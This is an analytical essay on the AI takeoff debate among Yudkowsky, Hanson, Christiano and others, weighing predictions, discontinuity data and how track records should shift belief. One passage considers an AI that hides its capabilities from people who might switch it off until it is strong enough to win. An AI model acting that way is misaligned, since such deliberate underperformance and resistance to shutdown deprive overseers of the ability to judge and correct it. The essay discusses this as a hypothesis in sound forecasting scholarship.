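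Yudkowsky also proposed a test. He guessed that Hanson would next argue that the real world, unlike Go, is full of facts that took people centuries to learn and that AI could not absorb quickly. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for signs that it was wrong. Hanson didn't adopt the assumption, but it turned out to be wrong, because language models absorbed a large share of written human knowledge in months of training. This may be the best example of someone on the fast side naming a test in advance. Even so, the result fits poorly with Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind had succeeded by discarding human knowledge, whereas the first broadly capable systems depended on it.

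The claim that DeepMind had pulled ahead of other laboratories held for little more than six months. In May 2018 Facebook released its own program, based on DeepMind's published methods, and it won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. A lead that short is closer to what Hanson's theory implies.

### The breadth of language models

Language models provided the evidence Hanson had asked for. They are the broadest AI systems anyone has built, and their architecture has changed much less than their abilities. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 but nearly the same design. If complexity means the number of different parts engineers must design and fit together, Hanson's prediction failed.

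He could still say that the complexity is in what the network learned, but every large trained network is complex in this sense, including AlphaGo Zero, so his test could have had only one result. He would save his theory by giving up the prediction that made his second reply worth taking seriously.

Yudkowsky did not expect such simple designs to be so general either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him describing GPT-3 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as having "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He argues that they covered wide domains by memorising shallow patterns from very large datasets, and lacked something that even a chimpanzee has. This explanation is reasonable, but his accompanying forecast of a major architectural change was too vague to be proved wrong.

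Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo was not very surprising. Yudkowsky objected that saying so afterwards was not enough. He instead credited Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's early work on language models, with saying in advance that scaling would work.

In November 2021, Christiano predicted that over the next ten years powerful systems would learn mostly by imitating human behaviour over short stretches, and that developers would then adjust them using much less feedback on longer tasks. This is a good description of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it released a year later, though developers now seem to rely more on the second stage than he suggested. The prediction was successful, but it has little to do with takeoff, since someone who expected a foom could have agreed with it.

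### Large gains in ability, small effects on output

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano suggested that weaker AI might raise economic growth to 50% a year, probably years before the most powerful AI arrived. AI can now do a good deal of research, but the world economy still grows at about 3% a year.

People have defended the gradualist view in two incompatible ways. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense has not begun, so there has been little chance to learn how fast it will be. Another thought it has begun under conditions nobody had modelled, because AI's abilities are more uneven than people expected. A system can outdo most humans at some kinds of work without being generally intelligent, so the old definition of takeoff no longer fits. The first participant replied that the world is plainly not transformed yet, so if takeoff has begun,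 it is the kind Christiano would call fast.

That reply is correct. Saying that takeoff has not begun leaves Christiano's theory unchanged, and the theory could still be proved wrong because it requires the four-year doubling to come before much more powerful AI. The theory loses that test if its defenders change the definition and say that takeoff has begun unevenly, since nobody has said what an uneven takeoff would rule out.

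The fast side had less to explain. Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that world output is the sum of so many things, with so many bottlenecks between them, that a leap in one part hardly raises the total. He doubted that ten times as many programmers would raise it much, though he was less sure of this. Coding agents have since partly tested this, and the results so far fit his view. He also said that cars that could handle 99% of situations could be very valuable in a new city built around them, with no other cars on the road, but that nobody would be allowed to build such a city.

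*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests another reason output might not rise early. An AI that expected people to switch it off might hide how capable it was until it was strong enough to win. This is a poor explanation for any particular year of slow growth, because it fits better the less capability anyone observes. It would need separate support, such as experiments showing that models deliberately underperform.

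Cotra questioned the argument about regulation at the time. She expected that large gains could come entirely from lightly regulated work that consumers never see, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and logistics. This prediction has been about half right. Revenue from coding tools and spending on AI chips have grown enormously, but manufacturing and shipping in general have not seen a comparable surge. The prediction also does little to distinguish the two sides, since Yudkowsky had also picked a coding product as the most likely to see a sudden jump in income.

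In a discussion with colleagues, Christiano had described one scenario that resembles events so far. AI's output doubles every year until AI takes over the work of improving itself, after which the doublings take six months, three months and so on. Because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months adds up to 12, every later doubling would fit into a single year. AI would have no physical effect on the economy beforehand. He called this the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible, and thought it unlikely but coherent. If it happened, he could fairly say that he had considered it, but it would still count against him.

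### Whether some measure always looks smooth

The most general complaint about gradualism is that its defenders can always find some measure on which progress was smooth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody could have plotted it until they knew what to measure.

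Go is a good test because people had been measuring how well programs played it for decades. Programs had improved by about one stone, the usual unit of handicap, each year. Bostrom extrapolated a similar trend in his 2014 book and thought a program might beat the world champion in about a decade, but it took two years. Christiano then estimated how far ahead of the trend DeepMind's best program of 2017 had been, and he revised his estimate as he worked.

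| Method | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| In stones: 7–10 ahead, of which about 3 came from more computing power | About 6 |
| Allowing for possible exaggeration in DeepMind's ratings | About 5 |
| In Elo points: 3,200 gained since 2012 at a normal rate of 200 a year, or 16 years' progress in 5 | 11 |
| Allowing for faster hardware and for ratings that self-play inflates | 7–9 |
| His final estimate | About 10 |

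Elo is the standard rating system for chess and Go. Yudkowsky thought it was the obvious measure, and suspected that someone had searched in hindsight for a unit, the stone, that made AlphaGo's leap look small. Christiano answered that he used "stone" to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed. That rules out hindsight, but it also makes the result stronger evidence against Christiano's expectation of smooth progress, because progress in Go was not smooth on a measure chosen in advance.

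CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) defends an earlier post by the same author, which used the steady rise of computer chess ratings as evidence that exponential growth in computing power can produce slower growth in performance. Some readers had objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential improvement. They had a point, because a player rated d points above an opponent should score 10^(d/400) times as many points. A rating gain of 200 points a year therefore multiplies that ratio by about 3.2 every year, so the same record shows linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in the ratio of points scored.

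Measuring a jump in years avoids this problem. A program ten years ahead of the straight line is also ten years ahead of the exponential curve, since both describe the same games. But people still have to choose which quantity to measure and which curve to extend.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers substantially updated in 2020, used this method on the history of technology. They looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures such as bridge length or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and extrapolated each earlier trend. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in that time, so they would record a discontinuity of 95 years. They counted anything over ten years as substantial and anything over 100 as large. They called a discontinuity robust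 if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the departure obvious.

| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Robust and large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 in the last column. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had one, but AI Impacts had deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the figure is at best an upper limit. In a separate survey of 50 technologies, Nuño Sempere estimated that about four (8%) would have a large and robust discontinuity. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not so rare that a theory that predicts one is absurd. Grace (2020) wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that they were more common than she used to think.

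The result often depended on the measure chosen. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it isn't clear that they made a given explosion any cheaper. The first transatlantic telegraph cable made a jump of about 2,000 years for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

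The choice of curve can matter just as much. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it was about 400 years early. But a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, fits the record for British warships better, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. A gradualist who could choose the curve afterwards could easily make the ship look ordinary.

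Both sides can find support in the study. Christiano expects sudden gains mainly in things nobody has been trying to optimize. The study found 32 large discontinuities in the sixteen trends that tracked secondary features of products, such as a ship's size, and none in the six that were closer to a product's main purpose. This pattern fits his view, but Grace noticed it after collecting the data, and she lists the direct question of whether more effort makes progress smoother as still open.

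Some of the jumps also have the form that Yudkowsky expects, in which steady progress produces a sudden leap once it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 a converted bomber did so at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. But as Grace points out about the first intercontinental missiles, someone watching the faster trend could have seen such a leap coming. If self-improvement works like this, someone should be able to name the trend and the threshold beforehand.

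The study provides much less evidence about AI itself. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012, though only two earlier years of contest results were available for comparison with AlexNet. Ten years is also far too high a threshold for a field that moves so quickly. At the recent growth rates of METR's time horizons, a system ten years ahead of trend would be 17 to 30 doublings ahead. A system one year ahead might matter a great deal in a takeoff, but the study would not count it. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the study also would not count a case where a field stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once.

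Christiano had a good general answer to Yudkowsky's complaint about choosing measures after the event. If several measures look sensible in advance, a gradualist should give each of them a higher chance of staying smooth than Yudkowsky does, so the two could bet on them beforehand, though they never agreed on such bets. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against anyone who does choose a measure afterwards.

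### Classifying the repairs

The table applies Lakatos's criteria to each reply. "Untested" means that the reply makes a new claim which events have not yet settled.

| Result | Reply | New checkable claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advanced without self-improvement | Yudkowsky: it matters only past a threshold | AI well above von Neumann's level will foom | Not reached across the board | Untested |
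| AlphaGo Zero | Hanson: it was one more narrow tool | Strong, broad systems will be complex | Language models have simple designs | Failed, like Vulcan |
| AlphaGo Zero | Christiano: few people had worked on Go | Jumps are rare where investment is heavy | Mostly right so far | Weakly progressive |
| Broad language models | Yudkowsky: their generality is shallow | Smarter models need a major new architecture | Too vague to fail | Adds almost nothing |
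| Ordinary economic growth | Gradualists: takeoff has not begun | None | The original prediction is still open | No repair |
| Ordinary economic growth | Cotra: gains come first where regulation is light | Software and hardware lead, along with manufacturing and logistics | Right about software and chips | Partly confirmed |

Hanson gets the worst mark in the table partly because he made a prediction in his second reply that people could check, and it failed. Yudkowsky made no clear prediction in his remark about shallow generality. By Lakatos's rules, a programme is degenerating in either case, but people learned more from Hanson's failure. He can still drop the claim about complex design and keep his view that no small group gets far ahead, which the quick imitation of AlphaGo Zero supported.

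Yudkowsky has said at what threshold he would be confident of a foom. He could improve his position by adding a lower limit, which he has not yet given, at which the absence of a foom would start to worry him. For example, he might say that he would think his view of self-improvement was wrong if AI did all of a leading company's research for a year without human help and progress did not accelerate sharply.

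Christiano's reply about Go is the strongest, but it depends on what counts as a field. One critic observed that few people were working on powered aircraft before the Wright brothers, though many were working on flight if that includes balloons. After a sudden takeoff, a gradualist could likewise say that AI was a crowded field but the winning technique had been neglected. Christiano answered that a new approach usually starts out worse than the one it replaces and attracts heavy investment before it overtakes, so observers would see the gap between them narrow first. This makes his claim easier to test, because a neglected technique that overtook well-funded AI within a few months would count against it.

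The reasoning models of late 2024, which sped up progress on Epoch AI's general index, are the closest thing to such a technique so far. But OpenAI, which introduced them, was already one of the best-funded companies in the field, and DeepSeek released a comparable model within about four months.

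## Whether a theory of an unprecedented event owes advance predictions

Judging takeoff theories by their predictions assumes that they ought to have made some. Yudkowsky challenged a similar assumption in 2021, when Ngo asked which successful predictions supported Yudkowsky's view of how minds work. Neither persuaded the other in that conversation, which they later published.

They were not arguing about takeoff. Their subject was expected utility theory as an account of minds. On this theory, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

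EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. A 30% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 70% chance of one worth 0 have a combined expected utility of 30, so the agent prefers this gamble to a guaranteed outcome worth 20. Yudkowsky thinks that any mind able to solve many new problems will work roughly like this, whether evolution or an AI company produced it. Much of his pessimism about controlling AI rests on this claim.

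### Ngo's argument

Ngo's case has four steps:

1. People easily overestimate how strongly the known facts support an elegant theory that fits them. Smarter people than either of them had made this mistake.
2. Making predictions that could turn out to be false is close to the only reliable safeguard.
3. A deep theory has many applications, including some that nobody had thought of, so it should make successful predictions in unexpected places.
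4. Yudkowsky could not point to any such predictions from expected utility theory as he applied it to minds, and this is a warning sign.

Ngo accepted that fitting past data is important evidence, and he did not claim to have refuted the theory. But he found it strange that a theory could imply so much about things nobody can check yet and so little about things people can check now. He would have understood if Yudkowsky had called the lack of predictions a significant weakness, but he was surprised that Yudkowsky seemed not to regard it as a warning sign.

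### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky disputed the third step, saying that people have usually already made a deep theory's predictions on shallower grounds. Evolutionary psychology, for example, explains mental traits by how they helped our ancestors reproduce, and it predicts that people will enjoy sex. Yudkowsky argued that no other theory of the mind specifically predicts this, though a sceptic will call it common sense. If evolution had not shaped our desires, animals might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

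He is right that a fact everyone knows can support a theory, as the backward motion of the planets supported Copernicus. But people's enjoyment of sex supports only the very broad claim that natural selection shaped what they want. Ngo pointed out that many people have misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that these mistakes are very hard to detect without asking for new predictions. Biologists have also used evolutionary theory to make successful predictions of the kind Ngo wanted. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly a foot long, and predicted that there was a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists described the moth in 1903.

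Yudkowsky also argued that a theory deserves credit for known facts if it validly implies them. He deliberately chose ordinary examples: people want some things more than others, and someone will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. Ngo objected that any theory can claim successes like these. Yudkowsky answered that this is true only if the theorist derives the predictions incorrectly. Ngo replied that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly. This seems to be Ngo's best argument, because outsiders can't check reasoning that nobody has fully written down.

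Yudkowsky said that there are only two major examples of general optimisers, natural selection and humans, and that people can either reason from those two as carefully as possible or profess modesty while relying on some other, unstated theory. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of predictions worse. Infinitely many curves pass through any two points, so a perfect fit to both is little evidence of where a third will fall. Yudkowsky is still right that people who refuse to theorise will make forecasts anyway, and that leaving their assumptions unstated doesn't make those assumptions safer.

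Yudkowsky said that people have to act on the evidence they have. Someone lost in a forest tries to work out which way is north without waiting for a tested theory of forests. He added that this person shouldn't walk as confidently as someone with a detailed map. He also said that superforecasters often do well without a clearly stated theory. This example supports Ngo's position more than Yudkowsky's, because we only know superforecasters are well calibrated from scoring the many predictions they recorded in advance.

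### Thermodynamics and the central limit theorem

Yudkowsky contrasted his forecasts with predictions from thermodynamics. If someone proposed a perpetual motion machine, he would simply say that nobody can build one. He adds disclaimers to his claims about the future because he doesn't have that kind of theory for them.

Thermodynamics limits the efficiency of a heat engine to 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can therefore turn at most half the heat it absorbs into work. If an inventor demonstrated such an engine with an efficiency of 60%, a physicist would look for a hidden source of energy before doubting the theory. So even thermodynamics has a protective belt, but physicists have good reason to trust it because it also sets an exact limit that anyone can test and no engine has ever beaten.

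In 2008 Yudkowsky thought he understood optimization only well enough to draw loose conclusions. He could say that progress ought to speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time would halve. *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that such knowledge is mainly useful for ruling out what cannot work. Yudkowsky's favourite example is Einstein, who narrowed down the possible theories of gravity largely by reasoning from general principles. A commenter on the essay replied that Einstein spent over a year on a wrong version and gave it up partly because it did not fit Mercury's orbit. He still needed an observation to choose the right theory from the few that remained.

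When Yudkowsky asked for a novel prediction made by the notion of probability, Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem. According to the theorem, the total of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve even if the individual quantities do not, provided they don't vary too wildly. For example, the total of 100 fair dice will fall between 317 and 383 about 95% of the time. But mathematicians have proved the theorem, so no experiment with dice could refute it. If the totals kept falling outside that range, we would conclude that the dice were loaded or were affecting one another.

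Yudkowsky replied that, by this standard, he could claim every optimization algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction. He thought this would be too easy, and would not show whether AI systems work that way inside. A commenter later suggested reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, as an example. Its central equation sets the value of each situation equal to the immediate reward plus the best expected value the agent can reach next. DeepMind used a method based on this equation to train an AI to play Atari games. This shows that engineers can build successful agents with the mathematics of utility, but not that a network trained in some other way will come to resemble such an agent.

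Yudkowsky later said that Ngo was treating probability theory and Newton's theory of gravity as the same kind of idea. He thought the right question about an abstraction was how we know a real thing resembles it. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was definite enough to predict anything outside a few artificial cases. He compared using it to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. An advance prediction would help him tell a definite concept from an evocative metaphor.

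Takeoff theories raise the same issue. The dispute is over whether AI research will follow a pattern of compound growth, and for how long, not over the mathematics of compound growth.

### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, responded with a prediction of the kind Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back again, but they should not waste energy by doing both at once. Expected utility theory extends this to a whole network of reactions. Wentworth predicted that, at any given time, we should be able to assign a value to every substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

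This rules out some patterns whatever the values are. Let v_A, v_B and v_E be the values of A, B and the energy spent, and suppose the cell runs both reactions:

- Turning A and energy into B requires v_A + v_E ≤ v_B.
- Turning B back into A requires v_B ≤ v_A.

Together these imply v_E ≤ 0, which would make energy worthless to the cell. The same reasoning applies to a loop of any length, so biologists could look for violations without knowing the values beforehand. Wentworth said he had not seen any experimental results on this, so it was an advance prediction.

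He also expected occasional exceptions. For example, a cell might burn energy so that it can respond quickly to a change, and his simple model leaves out the value of being ready. He therefore added a fallback prediction that wherever a cell seems to waste resources, investigators should find that it gets some benefit the model leaves out.

Another commenter worried that this made the theory unfalsifiable, because it could survive even if its main prediction was wrong. Wentworth replied that the fallback could fail too. If biologists investigated an apparent waste and found no hidden benefit, he would count that heavily against expected utility theory.

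His reply works only if the search for a benefit could plausibly fail. Suppose biologists would find a benefit 90% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Finding one would then be 1.2 bits of evidence for the theory, and not finding one would be 2.6 bits against it. But cells are so complicated that a determined biologist may be able to find some use for almost anything a cell does. If biologists would find a benefit 90% of the time even if the theory is false, the search would not test the theory. To avoid this, biologists should agree beforehand on which benefits count and how long to look.

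The same approach could make the takeoff theories easier to test. Suppose AI took over all of a company's research and progress did not speed up much. A believer in foom might blame a shortage of computing power for experiments. He could then predict, as a fallback, that progress would accelerate sharply with ten times as much computing power. If he named no amount, he could blame the shortage indefinitely.

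### Which steps apply to takeoff

Ngo's warning about elegant theories applies to everyone in the takeoff debate. Yudkowsky drew on human evolution, Hanson on a few past changes in the growth rate, and Christiano on how competitive industries behave. Each could easily have overestimated how much the known facts he drew on supported his view.

Yudkowsky's reply that a deep theory's predictions are often already common sense is much less useful here. Few people would call a foom common sense, and there is no everyday fact that a fast takeoff theory clearly predicts and gradualism does not. Human evolution comes closest, but Christiano has his own explanation for it.

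Examples are also less scarce for takeoff than for minds. Researchers can study past technologies, growth in world output, and AI's progress at games and other tasks. Language models may be a third example of general intelligence, depending on how general we think they are.

Yudkowsky has a good reason to doubt that these examples settle much. In 2008 he accepted extending Moore's law to 2015, but not past the point where AIs do the chip research. The pace of Moore's law depended partly on how fast human engineers think, so the trend might not hold once AIs replace them. The same problem affects any trend that gradualists extend through takeoff. They can reply that AI will replace researchers gradually, but this is one of the claims in dispute.

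In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a fictional dialogue about AI danger, Yudkowsky argues that we should rely on comparisons with past cases only if there is just one defensible set of cases and the new case is as similar to them as they are to one another. Takeoff meets neither condition. Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry, and Yudkowsky compares it with a nuclear chain reaction. The gradualists' predictions therefore depend on a theory too, even when they look like simple extrapolation.

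The need to act applies equally to takeoff. A government may have to prepare for a leap even though nobody can predict when it would happen. This need is a reason to make decisions under uncertainty, but it is not evidence that a leap will happen.

How many predictions we should expect from a takeoff theorist depends on the theory's claims. Someone who says that a few insights matter more than computing power, or that one project's discoveries will not spread, is describing causes that already operate, so we can reasonably ask for predictions about the present. A theorist who says only that AI will improve very quickly after some threshold may be unable to predict much about next year, but should tell us how to recognise the threshold.

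In a second conversation with Ngo, published in February 2022, Yudkowsky would not reveal his specific ideas about how to build general AI. He thought that a true theory would be dangerous to publish and that a false one would make a bad basis for an argument. This may be a good reason for silence, but it leaves everyone else without the evidence. A commenter on the essay about deep knowledge complained that Yudkowsky told people they could not understand until they had done the homework, but refused to say what the homework was. The commenter thought outsiders should then change their minds only as far as Yudkowsky's general record justified. Yudkowsky could have reduced the problem by giving sealed, dated predictions to someone both sides trusted.

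### Who gains while progress stays ordinary

In the same conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became generally intelligent. Yudkowsky could not think of any in particular. He said that, on his model of the future, he would not expect to know this except in rare flashes of predictability.

If growth stays ordinary until the end, as Yudkowsky expects, a gradualist can forecast smooth progress every year and be right each time, while someone on the fast side can only wait for the leap. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about superintelligent AI but no testable ones about earlier systems. They were criticising a book in which Yudkowsky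 and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their target was his theory of what AI will want, but the objection applies equally to a theory of takeoff that makes no testable predictions about the present.

Yudkowsky gives his fullest answer to this sort of objection in his dialogue. In it, a salesman points out that everyone who withdrew money from a fund after two years received 144% of what they had put in. A critic thinks the fund is a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, but can't say whether it will collapse in the next two years. The salesman calls the critic's theory unfalsifiable and boasts that his own prediction of another 144% is bold and clear.

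The critic replies that being easier to refute doesn't make a theory more likely to be true. A single toss can refute the theory that a coin always lands heads but not the theory that it is fair, yet this is no reason to assume that a coin found in the street always lands heads. Someone running towards a cliff may be unable to say whether he will have fallen within five seconds, but that doesn't make it more scientific to believe that he can fly.

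These examples show that a theory can be reasonable without giving a date, but it can still lose credibility while the event it predicts fails to happen. Suppose the critic gives the fund a 50% chance of surviving each two-year period, while the salesman gives it 100%. Each period the fund survives is 1 bit of evidence for the salesman, so three periods move the odds towards him by a factor of eight. A reader who was 99% sure that the fund was a fraud should now be about 93% sure. The critic is still probably right, because steady gains of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn honestly.

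Yudkowsky's case for a leap is weaker than the critic's case against the fund in one important way, because nobody has seen an AI foom, while investigators have seen many Ponzi schemes collapse and everyone has seen things fall off cliffs. The starting confidence of 99% therefore has no equivalent that both sides of the takeoff debate would accept. Gradualists also have a better case than the salesman, because Christiano gives a reason why progress should stay smooth.

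### When silence costs a theory credit

In a LessWrong discussion about AI risk, one participant said he expected AI to look great until it exploded. Another replied that a theory on which anything can happen before the explosion should lose credibility relative to one that concentrates its probability on what actually happens. The first answered that they would probably both make the same short-term predictions, so their theories would gain equal credibility.

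Either could be right, depending on what the fast theory predicts for ordinary years. Suppose a gradual theory gives each year a 70% chance of progress on trend, a 29% chance of ordinary progress off the trend, and a 1% chance of a leap. Suppose also that the results of different years are independent, and that progress stays on trend for five years, after which AI passes the threshold and leaps in the sixth. The table compares the gradual theory with three versions of a fast theory.

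| Version of the fast theory | On trend | Off trend | Leap | Gradual theory's lead after five years | Fast theory's lead after the leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the trend and expects a leap only past a threshold | 70% | 29% | 1% before the threshold, 10% in the first year after it | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Follows the trend but thinks a leap could come in any year | 64% | 26% | 10% | 0.7 bits | 2.6 bits |
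| Has no idea what ordinary years will look like | 45% | 45% | 10% | 3.2 bits | 0.1 bits |

The gradualist's five successful forecasts in the top row do not favor his theory, because the fast theory gave exactly the same probabilities. Counting successes would wrongly put him ahead, since his opponent appears to have made none. In the middle row, the fast theory loses a little support each year because the leap it allowed for has not happened.

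The bottom row shows a theory on which anything could happen. Five years on trend move the odds against it by a factor of nine, and even a leap barely brings it back to level. But concentrating probability can also hurt a theory. If only two of the five years had been on trend, this theory would have been 0.6 bits ahead before the leap, because its rival put too much probability on the trend.

Another participant in the discussion objected that a theory of good moves in Go shouldn't lose credit because its author plays chess badly. The objection is fair if the theory covers only what happens after a threshold and its supporters use the best available forecasts for everything earlier. They should say so in advance, because otherwise they can claim to have expected the outcome whether the trend holds or breaks.

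Yudkowsky seems closest to the top row, because he told Christiano that he would also start from current trends when forecasting the next few years. But he has been less definite about where the threshold is. He told Ngo that complicated systems usually contain thresholds as well as smooth changes, and that we should expect some odd ones in the history of AI. If thresholds could be anywhere, a leap could come in any year, and his theory should lose a little credit each year without one. Ngo gave a reason to expect fewer thresholds, which is that people will do whatever an AI cannot, so the effect of each new ability will be more gradual.

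Yudkowsky also wanted advance predictions from the other side. He told Ngo that he would not be impressed by a graph that made AI's history look continuous unless somebody at the time had used it to predict roughly the right abilities. This is very close to what Ngo asked of him. Yudkowsky could defend asking less of his own theory by saying that anyone who claims to know the curve should be able to forecast from it, whereas he claims not to know it. But by the same reasoning, he can't earn credit for a smooth period merely because his theory allowed it.

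### What Yudkowsky did predict about AI and science

Yudkowsky said more about the present than he suggested. In the second conversation, he argued that science needs deeper thinking than the shallow kind he saw in GPT-3. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable and correct scientific papers, and he mostly expected the same of a GPT-5 that was just GPT-3 with more layers and training. He also thought it would be quite weird if AIs that could talk like people and run their own companies remained bad at science for long.

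Ngo predicted that mathematics would be like Go, and that AI could do it shallowly with some new techniques. He earns little or no credit over Yudkowsky for AI's later success in mathematics, because Yudkowsky also said he sensed that mathematics was shallower than science. It is also unclear whether the AI is thinking shallowly.

Yudkowsky was less certain about what people might do with shallow systems within five years. He said that if such a system produced real science, he would ask whether it had learned shallow things that added up to something deep. This is a fallback prediction like Wentworth's, with the same weakness. It can't fail if people call an AI's thinking deep merely because it has done science.

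Yudkowsky gave some independent signs of depth. A deep thinker would discard the generalisations behind its earlier answers, invent new ways to represent a question, and work out which questions to ask. It would do this in unfamiliar fields where developers could not practically simulate a billion examples for it to learn from. Researchers could test an AI for these abilities before takeoff. Yudkowsky's theory also implies that the abilities should make an AI capable in many fields at once, so an AI that showed them in one science but stayed weak in most others would be evidence against the theory.

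## How far a track record should move belief

Anyone who uses old predictions to revise a belief about takeoff has to grade them, decide what the grades imply about the theory as well as its author, and count the separate tests among them. People who have to plan must also decide when to stop waiting for more evidence. A mistake in any of these steps can make a record look far more informative than it is.

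### Grading and the choice of items

In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) accused Yudkowsky of implying that he had a strong forecasting record when he had none. The essay compares him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without saying when, then takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 wants forecasts that are recorded beforehand, clear enough for people to agree on the outcome, stated with probabilities, and numerous enough to rule out luck and cherry-picking. The Olympiad bet meets the first three requirements, but it is a single forecast.

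Yudkowsky's reply in the comments shows how hard it is to grade informal predictions. In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, had just moved their forecast date for an early form of general AI about five years closer. Yudkowsky publicly wondered what Metaculus users would predict their own forecast would be three years later. Within a month the date had moved by about as much again, and he claimed a successful advance prediction. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, objected that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten it. A third, artifex, added that the date was so volatile that most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years. The site's median for general AI went from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022, then back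 to 2038.

Some statements without probabilities are still clear enough to grade. Zack Davis quoted Hanson's prediction that AIs able to use the Cyc database would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models have plainly refuted this. But Davis thought the question of whose worldview was "less surprised" by events was too subjective, since people can rationalise the answer almost as easily as the worldview itself. The 2023 audit of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate relied on judgements of this kind and narrowly favoured Hanson. A year earlier, in a comment on Jotto999's essay, Christiano had said he thought Yudkowsky's 2008 views looked better overall.

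Graders can disagree even about a simple fact, such as whether small teams lead the field. Christiano thought the growth of billion-dollar AI projects counted heavily against Yudkowsky's picture of a few people in a basement. Another commenter, habryka, replied that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, which did not seem so far from that picture. Ten months later Davis settled the point by counting about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, which habryka accepted as counterevidence.

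Choosing which predictions to include can distort a track record more than grading them badly. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) listed six apparent mistakes by Yudkowsky and called them cherry-picked. He later explained that they were the first examples that came to mind. He had meant to present them as the beliefs that guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but dropped this claim because the sample was probably biased.

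Suppose a forecaster's errors are independent, and we want to know whether he is wrong 10% or 30% of the time. If we draw six of his predictions at random and all six are wrong, the odds shift towards 30% by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, which is 9.5 bits of evidence. But if we search 100 of his predictions for six failures, we have a 94% chance of finding them even if his error rate is 10%, and are almost certain to find them if it is 30%. Finding six failures this way gives less than 0.1 bits of evidence.

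Garfinkel defended his selection by saying that Yudkowsky is already widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes. This is a good reason to publish the failures, but combining two biased samples doesn't produce a fair one. It would be better to choose a document or period before checking how its predictions turned out, as the 2023 audit partly did.

### From the person to the theory

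Under Christiano's original rule for the Olympiad bet, an AI gold medal would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter on Christiano's post showed that the rule is equivalent to an ordinary wager. If each man starts with 1,000 points and Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37, a gold medal leaves Yudkowsky with 1,333 and Christiano with 667. If no AI wins gold, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky 963.

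The commenter who preferred a factor of 1.05 for a win suggested 1.005 for a loss. Another commenter gave two reasons why a smaller update might be right: other evidence about the two men was not independent of the bet, and the bet compared what two people thought after a few hours, whereas people wanted to know which model of AI was right. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling into a footnote.

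The doubling is correct for the two forecasts, while something close to 1.05 may be correct for the two theories. Let p be the probability a person stated and λ the chance that it really followed from his theory. If it did not, let g be the probability of the event whichever theory is true. Then:

P(event | theory) = λp + (1 − λ)g

With g at 12%, halfway between the two men's figures, the result depends heavily on λ.

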